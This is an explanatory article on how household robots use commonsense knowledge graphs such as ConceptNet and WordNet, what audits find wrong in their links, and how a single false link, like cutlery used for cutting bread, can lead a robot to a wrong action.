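# Human correction of commonsense knowledge graphs used by robots

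## How a robot uses a graph of everyday facts

A commonsense knowledge graph stores everyday facts, such as that knives cut and that milk belongs in the refrigerator, in a form that a computer can search. Some household robots consult such a graph to decide where to look for an object, which tool to pick up, or what a person meant by a loosely worded request. Because nobody could type in every fact that a kitchen requires, developers fill these graphs largely with facts contributed by volunteers, taken from dictionaries and encyclopedias, or extracted automatically from text. Some of these facts are false or do not fit the home where the robot works. A person can correct the graph by finding such a fact and removing or replacing it, so that the robot stops acting on it.

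### Links, concepts and instances

The nodes of a knowledge graph stand for concepts, such as *knife* or *drink*. A link joins two nodes and carries a label for the relation between them, so that each link states one fact. The usual notation is (head, relation, tail), as in (knife, used for, cut). Researchers also call a link an edge, a triple, an assertion or simply a relation. Here is an invented kitchen graph of six links:

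- (milk, is a, drink)
- (coffee, is a, drink)
- (drink, stored in, refrigerator)
- (refrigerator-1, instance of, refrigerator)
- (knife, used for, cut)
- (scissors, similar to, knife)

Most of these nodes represent kinds of things, but *refrigerator-1* represents one appliance in one kitchen, and the robot can attach a map position to it. Such a node is called an instance. It represents a particular object in the robot's surroundings and is linked to a general concept. Without instances, the robot could infer that milk belongs in refrigerators but would not know where to find one.

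The boundary between concept and instance is not always clear. In *Memory Nets*, Eggert, Deigmöller and colleagues (2019) described a knowledge base they built at the Honda Research Institute Europe without this distinction. They argued that "my dog" is an instance of "dog", but "my dog yesterday on our walk" could equally count as an instance of "my dog".

A fact can be true even if its link is missing from the graph. *Explainable Knowledge Graph Embedding* (Daruna, Das and Chernova, 2022) points out that even a large graph of a household can leave out true facts about it. Much of the work on robot knowledge graphs goes into filling these gaps.

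### ConceptNet and WordNet

Many robot graphs take their general links from ConceptNet, a free public graph of everyday knowledge. ConceptNet grew out of Open Mind Common Sense, a project launched at the MIT Media Lab in 1999. Volunteers contributed plain sentences about the world through the project's website. In *ConceptNet in Context*, Speer (2020) names Catherine Havasi, Push Singh and Thomas Lin among the project's creators and credits Hugo Liu with first turning its sentences into a graph. According to ConceptNet's *An open, multilingual knowledge graph*, Robyn Speer of the company Luminoso leads development of the current generation, ConceptNet 5.

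*ConceptNet 5.5* (Speer, Chin and Havasi, 2016) reports over 21 million links between more than 8 million nodes, with a core set of 36 relations. Those totals are a poor guide to how much a robot can use, because 18.1 million of the links come from Wiktionary, the volunteer-written dictionary, and much of what it offers is about words, such as their synonyms, antonyms and translations. The other three million or so come from sources that include Open Mind Common Sense and several online games that collected facts from their players. Speer and colleagues trace much of ConceptNet's character, with relations such as *PartOf* and *UsedFor*, to that project and the games.

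A ConceptNet link can include a record of its origin. For example, the record for a *UsedFor* link from "an example" to "explain something" contains a volunteer's user name, the sentence pattern the volunteer completed and a weight of 1.0. A node is usually just a word with all its meanings, so *lead* the metal and *lead* the dog's leash share one node. Speer and colleagues chose this design because ordinary text is ambiguous in the same way, which makes extraction easy.

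ConceptNet's development appears to have stopped, although the data remain free to use. The ConceptNet blog (2021) lists version 5.8, from May 2020, as the latest release and has no posts after April 2021. The latest visible update to the project's code, published under the account name commonsense, dates from January 2023. Roboticists still use the graph. *Generating Actionable Robot Knowledge Bases by Combining 3D Scene Graphs* (Nguyen, Pomarlan and colleagues, 2025) uses a catalogue of household objects that experts compiled partly by linking to ConceptNet.

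WordNet is an older, tidier graph that lexicographers built by hand at Princeton University. Its basic unit is a set of synonyms that stands for one sense of a word (Miller, 1995, *WordNet*), so *plant* has separate nodes for the organism and the factory. Version 3.0 has over 117,000 such sets. Links between general and specific senses let a program move from *knife* towards *tool*, but WordNet has no relation for what a knife is for or which drawer it belongs in, so a robot needs other sources for those facts.

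Princeton's edition of WordNet has hardly changed since version 3.0 came out in 2006. McCrae, Rudnicka and Bond count one maintenance release since then, in 2011, and they started an open-source copy because known errors were not being fixed. That copy, Open English Wordnet, has had a new edition every year since 2019, the latest on 31 December 2025.

Both resources serve programs that process language, but a robot also needs to know how to grip a bottle and what is on the table in front of it. Saxena, Jain and colleagues (2014) built RoboBrain at Cornell and Stanford. It linked facts from WordNet, Wikipedia and similar sources to images, grasps and movement paths from robotics projects, and had about 45,000 nodes and 100,000 links by November 2014. KnowRob, another early robot knowledge base, loads formal definitions of objects and actions and answers a robot's queries about them. Nguyen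 and colleagues still used it in 2025 to answer the questions that arise when a robot sets a table.

### Following a path

A graph is much more useful if the robot can also infer things that are not stored in it. An inference is a conclusion that the robot draws from several links, or from a model trained on those links.

Suppose someone asks for the milk and the robot cannot see any. None of the six links in the kitchen graph connects *milk* directly to a place, so the program has to infer where the milk is. It follows a link from *milk* to the broader category *drink*, finds that drinks belong in a refrigerator, and then follows a link from *refrigerator* to a specific one, *refrigerator-1*, where the robot begins its search.

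This works because of inheritance, which means that whatever the graph states about a general concept also applies to the more specific ones below it. In Memory Nets, a link from parent to child makes the parent's properties available to the child without copying them, so the child's node needs to store only what is new or more precise. Four of the seven basic link types are also transitive, so a link from A to B and another from B to C together count as a link from A to C, and chains can be any length. Eggert and colleagues connected the system to several wheeled robots in their office and gave it a simple dialogue for finding people. When someone asked where it had seen one of the researchers, it compared his last measured position with the positions of the rooms and answered that the robot Johnny had seen him in the lobby.

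### Computing probabilities

Knowing whether a path exists does little to help a robot choose among several possible answers. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of "Bring me something to drink", a request that leaves the robot to fill in the details. In the kitchen graph, the request leads to both milk and coffee, and the robot has no basis for choosing between them.

A Bayesian logic network adds the weights missing from the graph. Its developer writes general rules, some strict ("an object is in only one place at a time") and others with probabilities that depend on circumstances. For each situation, the program applies the rules to the people and objects present. This produces an ordinary Bayesian network, a set of variables whose probabilities depend on one another. The robot then enters what it has observed and computes how likely each answer is.

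In an invented example, the graph's links give the robot two candidates for what a person in this household wants in the morning, coffee with probability 0.7 and milk with probability 0.3. People who want coffee take a glass from the shelf one time in ten, and people who want milk do so eight times in ten. When the robot sees the person take a glass, the weight for coffee becomes 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 and the weight for milk becomes 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. Dividing each by their sum, 0.31, gives milk a probability of about 77 per cent, so the robot fetches the milk.

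RoboBrain instead gives each node and link a "belief", an estimate of how likely the stored information is to be accurate, based on the trust assigned to its source and on user feedback. A belief of 0.7 means there is some doubt about whether the link should be in the graph, whereas a probability of 0.7 in the invented network means that the household wants coffee on seven mornings out of ten.

### Scoring links with an embedding

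Now suppose the robot has to open a bag and cannot find the knife. The scissors would work, but the graph has no link between *scissors* and *cut*. A knowledge graph embedding can supply the missing link. This model represents each concept as a list of numbers and each relation as an operation on those lists. It can then rate how plausible any link is, whether or not the graph already contains it.

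The rating comes from a scoring function, f(h, r, t), which takes a head, a relation and a tail and returns a number that is higher for more plausible links. During training, the model receives many links labeled true or false, and an algorithm adjusts the model until true links tend to score high and false ones low. One of the simplest scoring functions treats concepts as points on a map and a relation as a step in a fixed direction. It adds the step to the head and measures how far the result is from the tail. The score is the negative of that distance.

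Let *knife* be the point (1, 2), *used for* be the step (2, 0), and *cut* be the point (3, 2). The knife lands on *cut* and scores 0. *Scissors*, which training has placed near *knife* because the two share links, might be at (1.2, 1.9); it lands at (3.2, 1.9) and scores about −0.22. *Milk*, at (5, 0), lands far away and scores about −4.5. The developer sets a threshold for accepting links, because the score alone does not settle whether a link is true. With a threshold of −0.5, the model accepts (scissors, used for, cut) and rejects (milk, used for, cut), so the robot picks up the scissors. A stricter threshold would reject more false links, but also more true ones.

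Real embeddings have far more dimensions and need far more than six links. Daruna and colleagues trained theirs on facts from VirtualHome, a simulator of household activities. The facts cover 11 relations and 291 entities, including 189 objects, 43 locations and 35 actions. Their model, TuckER, combines head, relation and tail by multiplication rather than by adding a step, but the robot queries it the same way. To learn what a sponge is for, the robot puts each entity in the empty place in (sponge, used to, ?), computes its score and keeps the entities that reach the threshold.

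None of the three methods is limited to one task. Daruna and colleagues list earlier robot systems that used knowledge graphs to find objects in alternative places, substitute tools and interpret ambiguous commands. Many newer robots use a language model for such tasks, with or without a knowledge graph.

### What a person can inspect and delete

A person can inspect a graph by reading its links, including those that support a particular conclusion. Daruna and colleagues describe a robot that goes to the refrigerator to fetch coffee. When asked why, it answers that coffee is a food and that food belongs in the refrigerator. A listener with no training in computing can see the mistake and tell the robot that the coffee is in the pantry.

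Deleting a link removes it from the store, so the program can no longer use it as a step. ConceptNet's maintainers do this with a "blocklist", which the release notes for version 5.8 describe as a file where they enter by hand the links that the next build should leave out. Removing a link takes only one line in that file, but finding it takes much longer. The developer who wrote the notes had looked through many offensive word associations, could check them properly only in English, and asked users to report others by e-mail.

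A neural network has no single line that a person can delete to remove a fact. What it has learned about coffee is spread over many weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and each weight also affects answers about other things. Specialists have techniques for altering single facts in a trained network, but these require computation, and nobody can pick out a fact by reading the weights and delete it by hand. Embeddings have the same drawback. Their values are meaningful only relative to one another, as Daruna and colleagues explain, so no single dimension has its own meaning. But a person can still read and correct the links used to train the embedding, then have the model trained again.

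Some graphs are also harder for people to read than others. A person can correct (coffee, stored in, refrigerator) at a glance because somebody chose to store it in words. But one of RoboBrain's sample links connects *Grasping* to *DeepFeature23*, a pattern that a neural network extracted from data, and no householder could judge whether that link is right. Memory Nets goes further. Its node names have no function, and a concept's meaning lies entirely in its connections, because Eggert and colleagues wanted the system to work without a human interpreter.

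## What audits find wrong in extracted everyday knowledge

In audits of several graphs, people judged from 2 per cent to more than half of the sampled links false. Much of that variation comes from the programs that turn people's sentences into links, since the sentences themselves are mostly true.

### From a volunteer's sentence to an action pattern

One sentence in the Open Mind Common Sense collection reads "bread knives are for cutting bread". ConceptNet 4, an older version of the graph, stores it as (bread knife, used for, cut bread). That link is correct, but Diochnos (2013), in *Commonsense Reasoning and Large Network Analysis*, found that the record of its origin pairs the sentence with the wrong pattern, "X are Y", which stands for the relation *is a*. A program that rebuilt the graph's links from these patterns would store a bread knife as a kind of cutting.

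Only 833 of the 566,094 English links have a pattern that contradicts their relation. In other cases the link itself is wrong. Someone contributed the sentence "Schools have desks", and a program turned it into "Desk is a type of school", which became the link (desk, is a, school). Diochnos found this link while looking for rules that combine two links into a third. One candidate was that if A is near B, and B is part of C, then A is a C. This rule makes no sense, but the graph contained the predicted link in 253 of 4,252 cases, and most of those he examined were false or nonsensical. He suspected a programming error, in which case one repair to the code might remove many wrong links. However, some links cannot be traced to their sentences, because links in ConceptNet 4 refer to 39,312 source records that do not exist in the database.

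Volunteers also make mistakes. ConceptNet gives each link a weight for how strongly its sources support it. In a pilot check for *COMET-ATOMIC 2020*, Hwang, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2020) found that links with a weight of 0.5 or less were unreliable.

Even if (bread knife, used for, cut bread) survives all this, a robot cannot do much with it, because "cut bread" is a single node and the robot needs to know which word is the action and which is the object. *Situational Question Answering using Memory Nets* (Deigmoeller, Smirnov and colleagues, 2022) describes how the Honda Research Institute handled this. They used spaCy, a program that parses grammar, to split each phrase in ConceptNet's "used for" links into an action and an object, and took the tool from the head of the link. This gave them 5,887 action patterns, which are combinations of tool, action and object such as (knife, cut,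 orange).

A parser can easily misread a phrase of two or three words. In the made-up link (steam iron, used for, iron shirts), *iron* is a verb, but a parser could take it for a material and find no action. Many phrases are also incomplete. "Knife, used for, cutting" is true but leaves out what is cut, so it cannot become a complete pattern.

Each word in the patterns then needs a sense. Honda's graph, Memory Nets, takes its hierarchy from WordNet, which lists *bread* both as a food and as slang for money. Deigmoeller and colleagues left the choice between such meanings, called word sense disambiguation, to a language model trained on text in which people had marked the sense of each word. A wrong choice attaches a true pattern to the wrong node, so the robot will not find it when it needs to slice a loaf. The team picked the right concept by hand for the objects in their simulated home.

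Even a correctly extracted pattern can be wrong for a particular robot. A robot without a suitable gripper, for example, cannot cut with a knife as people do. *Assessing VLM-Driven Semantic-Affordance Inference for Non-Humanoid Robot Morphologies* (2026) tested whether vision-language models could infer what non-humanoid robots can do with various objects. For most actions, the models' mistakes were missing things a robot could do, which makes the robot too cautious, but lifting and cutting were exceptions.

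The Honda patterns were useful despite these risks. Deigmoeller and colleagues asked their system 321 questions about a simulated two-room home, such as whether there was something to drink on the table. It answered 77 per cent correctly without the extracted knowledge and 91 per cent with it. But the questions involved only 28 tools and 38 actions, so many of the 5,887 patterns probably did not affect any answer.

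### Recipes compared with ConceptNet

Deigmoeller and colleagues refer to an earlier Honda study for the accuracy of the extraction, Losing, Fischer and Deigmoeller (2021), *Extraction of Common-Sense Relations from Procedural Task Instructions using BERT*. It covers 63 kitchen tools, such as the bread knife and the wok. Ten people each had 20 minutes to list as many uses for the tools as they could, writing each use as a tool, an action and an object. They produced 539 answers, of which 386 were distinct, and these became the reference list.

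ConceptNet had 2,574 entries for the 63 tools under "used for" and "capable of", but these yielded only 1,322 complete relations. Losing and colleagues tried recipes as an alternative source, because recipe writers state things that people otherwise leave unsaid. They labeled the tool, action and object in 400 recipe steps, 230 of which contained a complete relation, and used the labeled steps to train BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. On steps it had not seen, the model mislabeled about 7 per cent of the words. Because one wrong label spoils a relation, it got only about half of the relations entirely right.

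A filter then removed many of the bad relations. It kept a relation only if WordNet listed the action as a verb and the object as a noun, and if the tool's name contained one of the 63 names on the list. This process produced 28,729 distinct relations from about 10 million recipe steps.

Losing and colleagues inspected about 3,000 relations by hand to estimate how many were false. They report the false share only in a chart, whose axis runs from 2 to 8 per cent. For relations extracted from recipes, the share falls when only those that occur at least five or nine times are kept, and it can then be lower than ConceptNet's. The recipe relations also exactly matched three times as many of the reference relations as ConceptNet did. Losing and colleagues blame the false relations mainly on the extraction, because what people had written was generally valid "in some context". That is a lenient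 standard for a robot, which has to act in one kitchen. The audit also covers only kitchen tools, so it does not show how many of the 5,887 patterns are wrong.

The fourth most frequent relation in the recipes, (blender, cut, butter), looks like an extraction error. It occurs 931 times. Pastry recipes commonly tell the cook to cut butter into flour with a pastry blender, a hand tool with curved wires or blades. The filter would shorten "pastry blender" to "blender", the name on its list, which probably produced the relation, although Losing and colleagues do not discuss it. A robot that followed the relation would put the butter in an electric blender. Requiring a relation to occur at least nine times would not remove this error, because it happens every time a recipe mentions the tool.

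In its looser settings, the matching test gives credit for a more general term, so (cutlery, cut, bread) can match (knife, cut, bread). But cutlery includes spoons, so a robot that uses inheritance would conclude that a spoon cuts bread. A looser match therefore shows that a source covers the right topic, but some conclusions drawn from the link may be wrong. Loose matching raises ConceptNet's scores more than those of the recipes, probably because ConceptNet's terms are more general.

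### Word senses and conclusions in thirteen domains

In *Situated Bayesian Reasoning Framework for Robots Operating in Diverse Everyday Environments*, Chernova, Chu and colleagues (2017) directly tested the choice of word senses, using the names of objects in ten kitchen photographs and three household chores: cooking spaghetti, doing laundry and cleaning. In WordNet, *pan* can mean a cooking utensil, a shallow metal container, the Greek god or the genus of chimpanzees. Their program chose the combination of senses that made the words in a list as similar to one another as possible, so a list that also contains *stove* and *saucepan* favors the utensil.

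The program chose the right sense for 78.5 per cent of the words from the chores and 83.9 per cent of those from the kitchen photographs. Chernova and colleagues attribute the difference to the length of the lists, because longer lists give the program more words to compare. The chores supplied at most 19 words and the photographs as many as 38.

They then built a Bayesian logic network for each of the 13 domains, with categories from WordNet and all other links from ConceptNet. In the main test, which they call forward inference, the program received an object's identity and had to infer its category, location, properties and uses. It counted a conclusion as true if its probability was above 0.5.

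| Conclusion about an object | Source of the links | Mean accuracy | Range over 13 domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category | WordNet | 96.0% | 93.5–98.6% |
| Location | ConceptNet | 78.5% | 72.7–86.8% |
| Properties | ConceptNet | 83.8% | 65.2–94.7% |
| Uses | ConceptNet | 87.9% | 79.2–93.7% |

Asking the opposite question, such as which objects belong in a refrigerator, gave slightly better results, with means of 81.8 per cent for locations, 87.1 for properties and 90.8 for uses.

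Chernova and colleagues attribute the high score for categories to WordNet's hand-built links. It probably also helps that WordNet lists each sense of a word separately. Once the program has selected the cooking sense of "pan", it can follow the links up to broader categories, whereas a ConceptNet link leads to another ambiguous word and a new choice of sense. Categories also vary less between homes than locations do, since a bowl is a vessel everywhere but households keep it in different places.

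The team wrote the correct answers by hand from common sense. Checking them against the views of five crowd workers changed the results by less than one percentage point. The location score of 78.5 per cent therefore measures agreement with general opinion about where things belong, and the robot could do much worse in a home with unusual habits.

ConceptNet contained so much noise that Chernova and colleagues left out every link that ended in a phrase of more than one word. Some noise remained, so they added a method for the robot to ask a person about doubtful links. The Honda team later split those multi-word phrases into action patterns.

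### Audits of whole graphs

Hwang and colleagues drew 3,000 links at random from each of four graphs of everyday knowledge. Three crowd workers rated each link, and the majority decided. They accepted 88.6 per cent of the links from the commonsense part of ConceptNet, rejected 7.5 per cent and gave no verdict on the rest. They accepted only 41.7 per cent of the links from TransOMCS, a graph of 18 million links that a program created from the grammar of sentences on sites such as Wikipedia, Yelp and Reddit. The gap was wider for the links that robots need most. Workers accepted 96.3 per cent of the "used for" links in ConceptNet and 31.6 per cent of those in TransOMCS. For locations, the figures were 89.4 and 34.3 per cent.

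Both graphs use the same set of relations, so most of this gap probably comes from the extraction. Losing and colleagues also extracted relations from text and got much better results, but they limited themselves to recipes and a fixed list of tools.

Raters often disagree about everyday facts. Hwang and colleagues measured a Fleiss' kappa of 0.46, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation* (2021) reports 0.41 for the same kind of rating of links that a language model wrote. A difference of a few points between two graphs may therefore mean little.

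The wording of the question also affects how many links workers accept. Hwang and colleagues' own graph includes inventive uses, such as wearing a popcorn bucket as a hat, and workers accepted only 82.3 per cent of its links about the uses of objects. They were judging whether each use was likely, and would probably have accepted more if they had judged whether it was possible, which is what a robot needs to know when it has to improvise a tool.

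Some developers now have language models write the links. Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026), in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to produce a graph of 38.4 million links. People checked a sample of 200 against the web and found 94.5 per cent true and 2 per cent false. Because only four links in the sample were false, the rate across the whole graph could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 5 per cent. At 2 per cent, the graph would contain about 770,000 false links.

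This is a large improvement on an earlier graph from the same group. *GPTKB v1.5* (2025) describes 100 million links by GPT-4.1, of which an automatic check judged 75.5 per cent true and 19.5 per cent false. For the new graph, Hu and colleagues used a newer model and had their program decide whether each name referred to something already in the graph. A simpler version without this step listed 365 members of the Eurozone, mostly duplicates under different names. The new graph lists 30, and the correct number is 21. In 9 of 100 cases where the program treated a new name as an alias of an existing entry, it chose the wrong entry.

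Each entry also has a short description, for example to distinguish the city of Munich from the film. *GPTKB 2.0* (2026), a companion paper, reports that the share of links judged true fell to 80 per cent when the judge could not see the description of the link's subject, because many of the same links were hard to interpret without context. Someone correcting a robot's graph would have the same difficulty with a link about *pan* that had no description.

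Hu and colleagues' graph mostly covers people, places and works of art, so its accuracy is a poor guide to the accuracy of knowledge about kitchens. *From Pixels to Concepts* (2026) is more relevant to robots. It describes a system in which large pretrained models write a graph of the objects in a robot's surroundings. About 61 per cent of the links were graded correct, but that figure may be too high because the grading counted every link that assigned an object to a class as correct. Links about color and material did best, at around 60 to 70 per cent, while links about how an object can be used had low accuracy. The system also stored *grasp* and *grasping* as different concepts.

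Language models also make mistakes when they extract links from existing text. *TripleGrader* (2026) mentions links that use "it" or "she" instead of a name, and links that state something the source never did. Its remedy is still to have people compare each link with the original sentence.

### Programs that look for wrong links

People cannot read through 38 million links. *A Survey of Task-Oriented Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (2025) gives the example of NELL, an automatically built graph in which about 26 per cent of the links, some 600,000, are wrong. Researchers have therefore written programs that rank links by how suspicious they look, so that people can check the most suspicious ones first.

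*GOLD* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2023) detects wrong links in graphs of everyday knowledge by combining three kinds of evidence. A language model processes the wording of the link, which helps catch errors such as (paint, used for, brush your teeth). A second component compares the link with rules that hold widely across the graph. For example, a painter is capable of painting a house, so (painter, is a, paint house) has the wrong relation. The third component compares the other links around the head with those around the tail, and it contributes most to the result.

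To test the detector, Deng and colleagues added false links to ConceptNet, then examined the links it ranked most suspect, taking as many as they had added. With the best version, between 84 and 88 per cent of these were planted, depending on how much noise the graph contained. The other 12 to 16 per cent were original ConceptNet links, which counted as false alarms because the test treats every original link as correct. Yet Hwang and colleagues' raters rejected 7.5 per cent of their ConceptNet sample, so some of the false alarms may have been real errors. The test also cannot show how many real errors the detector missed. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that planted noise needs further study, and *Enhancing Large Language Models with Reliable Knowledge Graphs* (2025) argues that common ways of simulating errors fail to capture real ones.

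The detector was also tested on a real graph written by GPT-3. Removing the links it flagged raised the average score of a question-answering model trained on the graph from 69.3 to 70.3 per cent across five tests, but lowered the score on three of them.

*Guiding Graph Embeddings using Path-Ranking Methods for Error Detection in Noisy Knowledge Graphs* (2020) provides better evidence on real errors. Annotators examined the links that its detector scored lowest in a graph extracted from text. They judged more than 85 per cent of them wrong and about 8 per cent correct. One wrong link listed Denmark as a part of neurons. A person checking such a list would waste little time on correct links, but would miss the wrong links that the detector scored higher.

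These methods have particular trouble with repeated errors. *Type Information-Assisted Self-Supervised Knowledge Graph Denoising* (2025) flags links whose head and tail types do not fit those of most other links. This should catch an isolated mistake, but a programming error like the one behind (desk, is a, school) could produce so many similar links that they look normal.

Requiring several models to approve a link can still leave errors, because models can share mistakes. *Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience* (2026) kept a link only if two language models both approved it, which removed 1,843 of 8,000 links. *Propagating construction-time knowledge quality into medical question answering* (2026) sorted 859 wrong links by how many extraction models had produced them. The relation was imprecise in 7 per cent of the errors from a single model and in 27 per cent of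 the 82 errors that three models shared. The sample is small, but it suggests that a vote among models removes random mistakes more readily than systematic ones.

### What an accuracy figure hides

Most audits count every link once, however often a robot would use it. Judging by the recipe relations, a robot might use some links far more than others. Of the 28,729 relations, (mixer, beat, butter) occurs 3,491 times and at least half occur only once, but a random sample is equally likely to include any of them.

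Scores for conclusions can also mislead if a program can score well by answering no. If a test asks whether a bowl belongs in each of 20 places, and the right answer is yes for three, a program that always answers no scores 85 per cent but identifies none of the places where the bowl belongs. Chernova and colleagues do not report correct yes and no answers separately, so their figures could have a milder form of this problem.

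An error rate does not distinguish harmless mistakes from dangerous ones. Losing and colleagues warn that a false relation can prevent a robot from finding a plan, or give it a wrong plan that leads to a severe failure. How much a false relation matters depends on how often the robot uses it and how much harm each use does.

In an invented example, a household graph has 1,000 links, 20 of them wrong. Eighteen concern things the family does not own, so the robot never uses those links. One sends the robot to the wrong cupboard for cinnamon about once a month, which wastes a minute. The last is (bleach, used for, rinse glasses), which the robot follows every evening. Deleting that link removes nearly all the danger but raises the graph's accuracy only from 98.0 to about 98.1 per cent.

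## How a wrong link becomes a wrong action

A wrong link does nothing until a robot uses it, and even then something may stop the error before the robot moves. Suppose someone asks a kitchen robot to cut a loaf of bread while the only knife is in the dishwasher. The robot consults a graph with three links:

- (knife, is a, cutlery)
- (spoon, is a, cutlery)
- (cutlery, used for, cut bread)

The third link is true of knives and false of spoons, but *spoon* inherits it too, so the robot can infer that a spoon will cut the bread.

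### From request to movement

People often leave the tool out of a request. If someone says "cut the bread" instead of "use the bread knife", the program queries the graph for anything that completes (?, used for, cut bread).

Some programs can stop at this point without giving an answer. *A light non-monotonic knowledge-base for service robots* (Pineda, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2017) describes a store of facts for the robot Golem-III that treats missing facts as unknown, so the robot can reply "I don't know" where many programs would reply "no". This helps when a link is missing from the graph, but not when a link is wrong, because the program then finds an answer and continues.

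The robot then follows the path from *spoon* up to *cutlery* and across to *cut bread*. A stored exception for spoons could block this step, but only if somebody had already noticed the problem. In Golem-III's knowledge base, a specific fact overrides a general one, so a developer can state that birds fly and penguins do not, and the robot will answer correctly about both. The same rule also lets a specific error override a correct general fact. If a graph correctly puts drinks in the refrigerator but wrongly puts milk in the cupboard, the robot goes to the cupboard for the milk.

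Another precaution is to follow only well-supported chains. Jakob, Jahl and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Commonsense Ontologies with Answer Set Programming*, extracted "is a" links from ConceptNet for use in homes that people share with robots. Their program follows a chain only while each link has a higher ConceptNet weight than the last. From "Rex is a puppy", it infers that Rex is a dog, a pet and a loyal friend. But the link from *pet* to *animal* has a lower weight, so the program stops and never infers that Rex is alive. The weights are a poor guide to whether several links make sense together, and the rule blocks true conclusions as well as false ones.

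A person can raise the weight of the blocked link, and the program then classifies Rex as an animal. A person can also switch off a link, which stops the program from drawing conclusions that depend on it. Few robot projects combine a public graph with human knowledge in this way. *Commonsense knowledge in cognitive robotics* (Töberg, Ngonga Ngomo and colleagues, 2024) reviews 52 studies and lists only one, an earlier paper by Jakob's group, as drawing on both ConceptNet and people.

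Next, the program matches *spoon* to an instance, a step that would stop the error in a home without spoons. Here the camera finds a spoon on the kitchen table and identifies it correctly, but that doesn't show that a spoon is the wrong tool.

Perception can also introduce errors. *CuriousBot* (2025) tested a physical robot that used a graph of the objects around it to explore by opening drawers, lifting cloth and pushing boxes. The robot succeeded in 82 per cent of trials. In some of the failures, imprecise mapping or an object-detection error made the graph inaccurate, and the robot then planned unreasonable actions.

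Before moving, many robots check an action's preconditions, the things that must be true for the action to work. In *JARVIS* (2022), a system for robots that take instructions in conversation, the rule for slicing requires the robot to be holding a knife and the object to be sliceable. This rule would stop the robot with the spoon, but it would also stop a robot with a pizza wheel, because it accepts only a knife. A more flexible rule might accept any tool used for cutting, but the program would have to look that up in the graph, where the wrong link would lead it to accept the spoon.

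A robot may consult the graph because a precondition has failed. In *Towards Robust One-shot Task Execution using Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (Daruna, Nair and colleagues, 2021), a robot repeats cleaning tasks after a single demonstration. One example is wiping a kitchen counter with a napkin from the cabinet. If the napkin is missing, the program queries an embedding of the graph for other places where it might be. If that fails, it looks for other objects that can do the job, and then for a different action with the same effect.

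This last substitution is risky because the program treats actions with the same effect as having the same preconditions. Wiping and rinsing both clean things, but rinsing can damage a laptop. The program reduces the risk with further queries about which objects suit the task, but the answers come from the same embedding.

The physical robot completed its task in 38 of 50 new settings, and all 12 failures came from problems such as precarious grasps. This suggests that the stored knowledge was good. However, the program works through a list of candidates, so a wrong suggestion may have delayed the robot without causing a failure.

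In the kitchen, the robot draws the spoon across the loaf but doesn't cut the crust. *Human Demonstrations are Generalizable Knowledge for Robots* (2023) describes a system that checks for this kind of failure by looking for flaws in the plan, then observing the result of each step. It revises the plan and retries what failed. Retrying can correct a loose grip, but it won't make a spoon cut bread. To recover, the robot has to work out that it chose the wrong tool. A person in the room would see this at once and could stop the robot.

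Checks for contradictions are unlikely to help with the spoon, because the cutlery link contradicts nothing else in the graph and nothing that the robot sees on the table. The research project *Belief Repair for Intelligent Autonomous Robots* dealt with robots whose beliefs do not match the world, such as a robot that is mistaken about which office it is in, but that robot can discover its mistake when it sees the wrong furniture. *A Holistic Approach for Enhancing Data Integrity and Reliability* (2022), which concerns robots for space missions, notes that methods for handling sensor failures are common, while few address logical inconsistencies at higher levels.

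### How errors multiply and spread

If each link in a three-link path is right with probability 0.9 and errors are independent, all three are right with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. The conclusion may be right a little more often, because a path with a wrong link can still reach a correct answer by luck.

Long lists of candidates have a similar problem. If a query returns ten candidates, each based on a separate link with a 0.9 chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 0.35, so the chance of at least one wrong candidate is 0.65. If 96.3 per cent of links are right, as Hwang and colleagues found for ConceptNet's "used for" links, the chance that every link in the path is right is 0.89, and the chance that the list contains an error is 0.31.

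A wrong candidate matters more in some tasks than in others. A robot searching ten places for a bowl loses a minute at each wrong one, but a robot cleaning a carpet stain could ruin the carpet with the first wrong liquid it tries.

These calculations no longer hold when several conclusions depend on the same link. Suppose a graph places 20 kinds of kitchen tool in one category. If it stores a fact separately for each tool, and each link has a 90 per cent chance of being right, two will be wrong on average, and it is almost impossible for all 20 to be wrong. If it stores the fact once for the whole category, with the same probability of being right, the average is still two errors, but there is a 90 per cent chance of no errors and a 10 per cent chance of 20.

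If ten candidates all depend on the category's link, the chance that the list contains an error falls from 0.65 to 0.10. But when there is an error, all ten candidates are wrong, so the robot can't recover by trying the next one.

The cutlery link is harder to find than a link that is wrong for the whole category. A developer who tests the robot with a knife sees it cut the bread and has no reason to suspect the graph. The error appears only when the knife is missing, which is when the robot most needs to infer a substitute.

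A wrong word sense spreads in much the same way. In *Situated Structure Learning of a Bayesian Logic Network for Commonsense Reasoning*, Garrison and Chernova built graphs for cooking, laundry and cleaning from short lists of object names. Most of the category errors involved names that the program had assigned the wrong sense at the start. If it takes *pan* to mean the Greek god, every category above that node is wrong for a kitchen, even though WordNet's links are correct.

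### A bowl in the refrigerator

Chernova and colleagues followed this chain on a physical robot in a small apartment. The robot first explored and recognized 11 kinds of object, including a fork, a cup and an apple. The program used the objects' names to build a Bayesian logic network with 97 nodes. The researchers then asked the robot to find a bowl, which it had not yet seen.

The program first had to choose a sense for *bowl*, which in WordNet can also mean a stadium or a container for tobacco. It correctly chose the round vessel and then ranked the places where one might be. The refrigerator, cabinet and cupboard tied for first with a probability of 1.000, and the kitchen followed at 0.933. The dishwasher, closet, food, sink and kitchen table scored between 0.72 and 0.79, while the dining room and bathroom scored below 0.3.

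Food ranks just above the sink, although it is not a place. This error did not affect the robot's search, because the researchers had given the robot a map of the apartment and the program kept only places on that map. That left the refrigerator, cabinet, cupboard, sink and table. The robot looked for the bowl in the refrigerator first, then found it in the cabinet.

To train the network, the program generated artificial examples based on ConceptNet's weights and on how closely the words were related. A value of 1.000 therefore probably means that bowls and refrigerators are strongly associated. It cannot be the chance of finding a particular bowl in the refrigerator, because the cabinet and the cupboard had the same value, and one bowl cannot be certain to be in all three places. The tie gave the robot no reason to try the cabinet first.

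The refrigerator link is reasonable in general but was unhelpful in this apartment, so whether it is wrong depends on the household. The search also shows that such an error can do little harm when the robot only has to look and has other places to try. However, this was a single demonstration, so it doesn't show how often a robot would go to the wrong place first.

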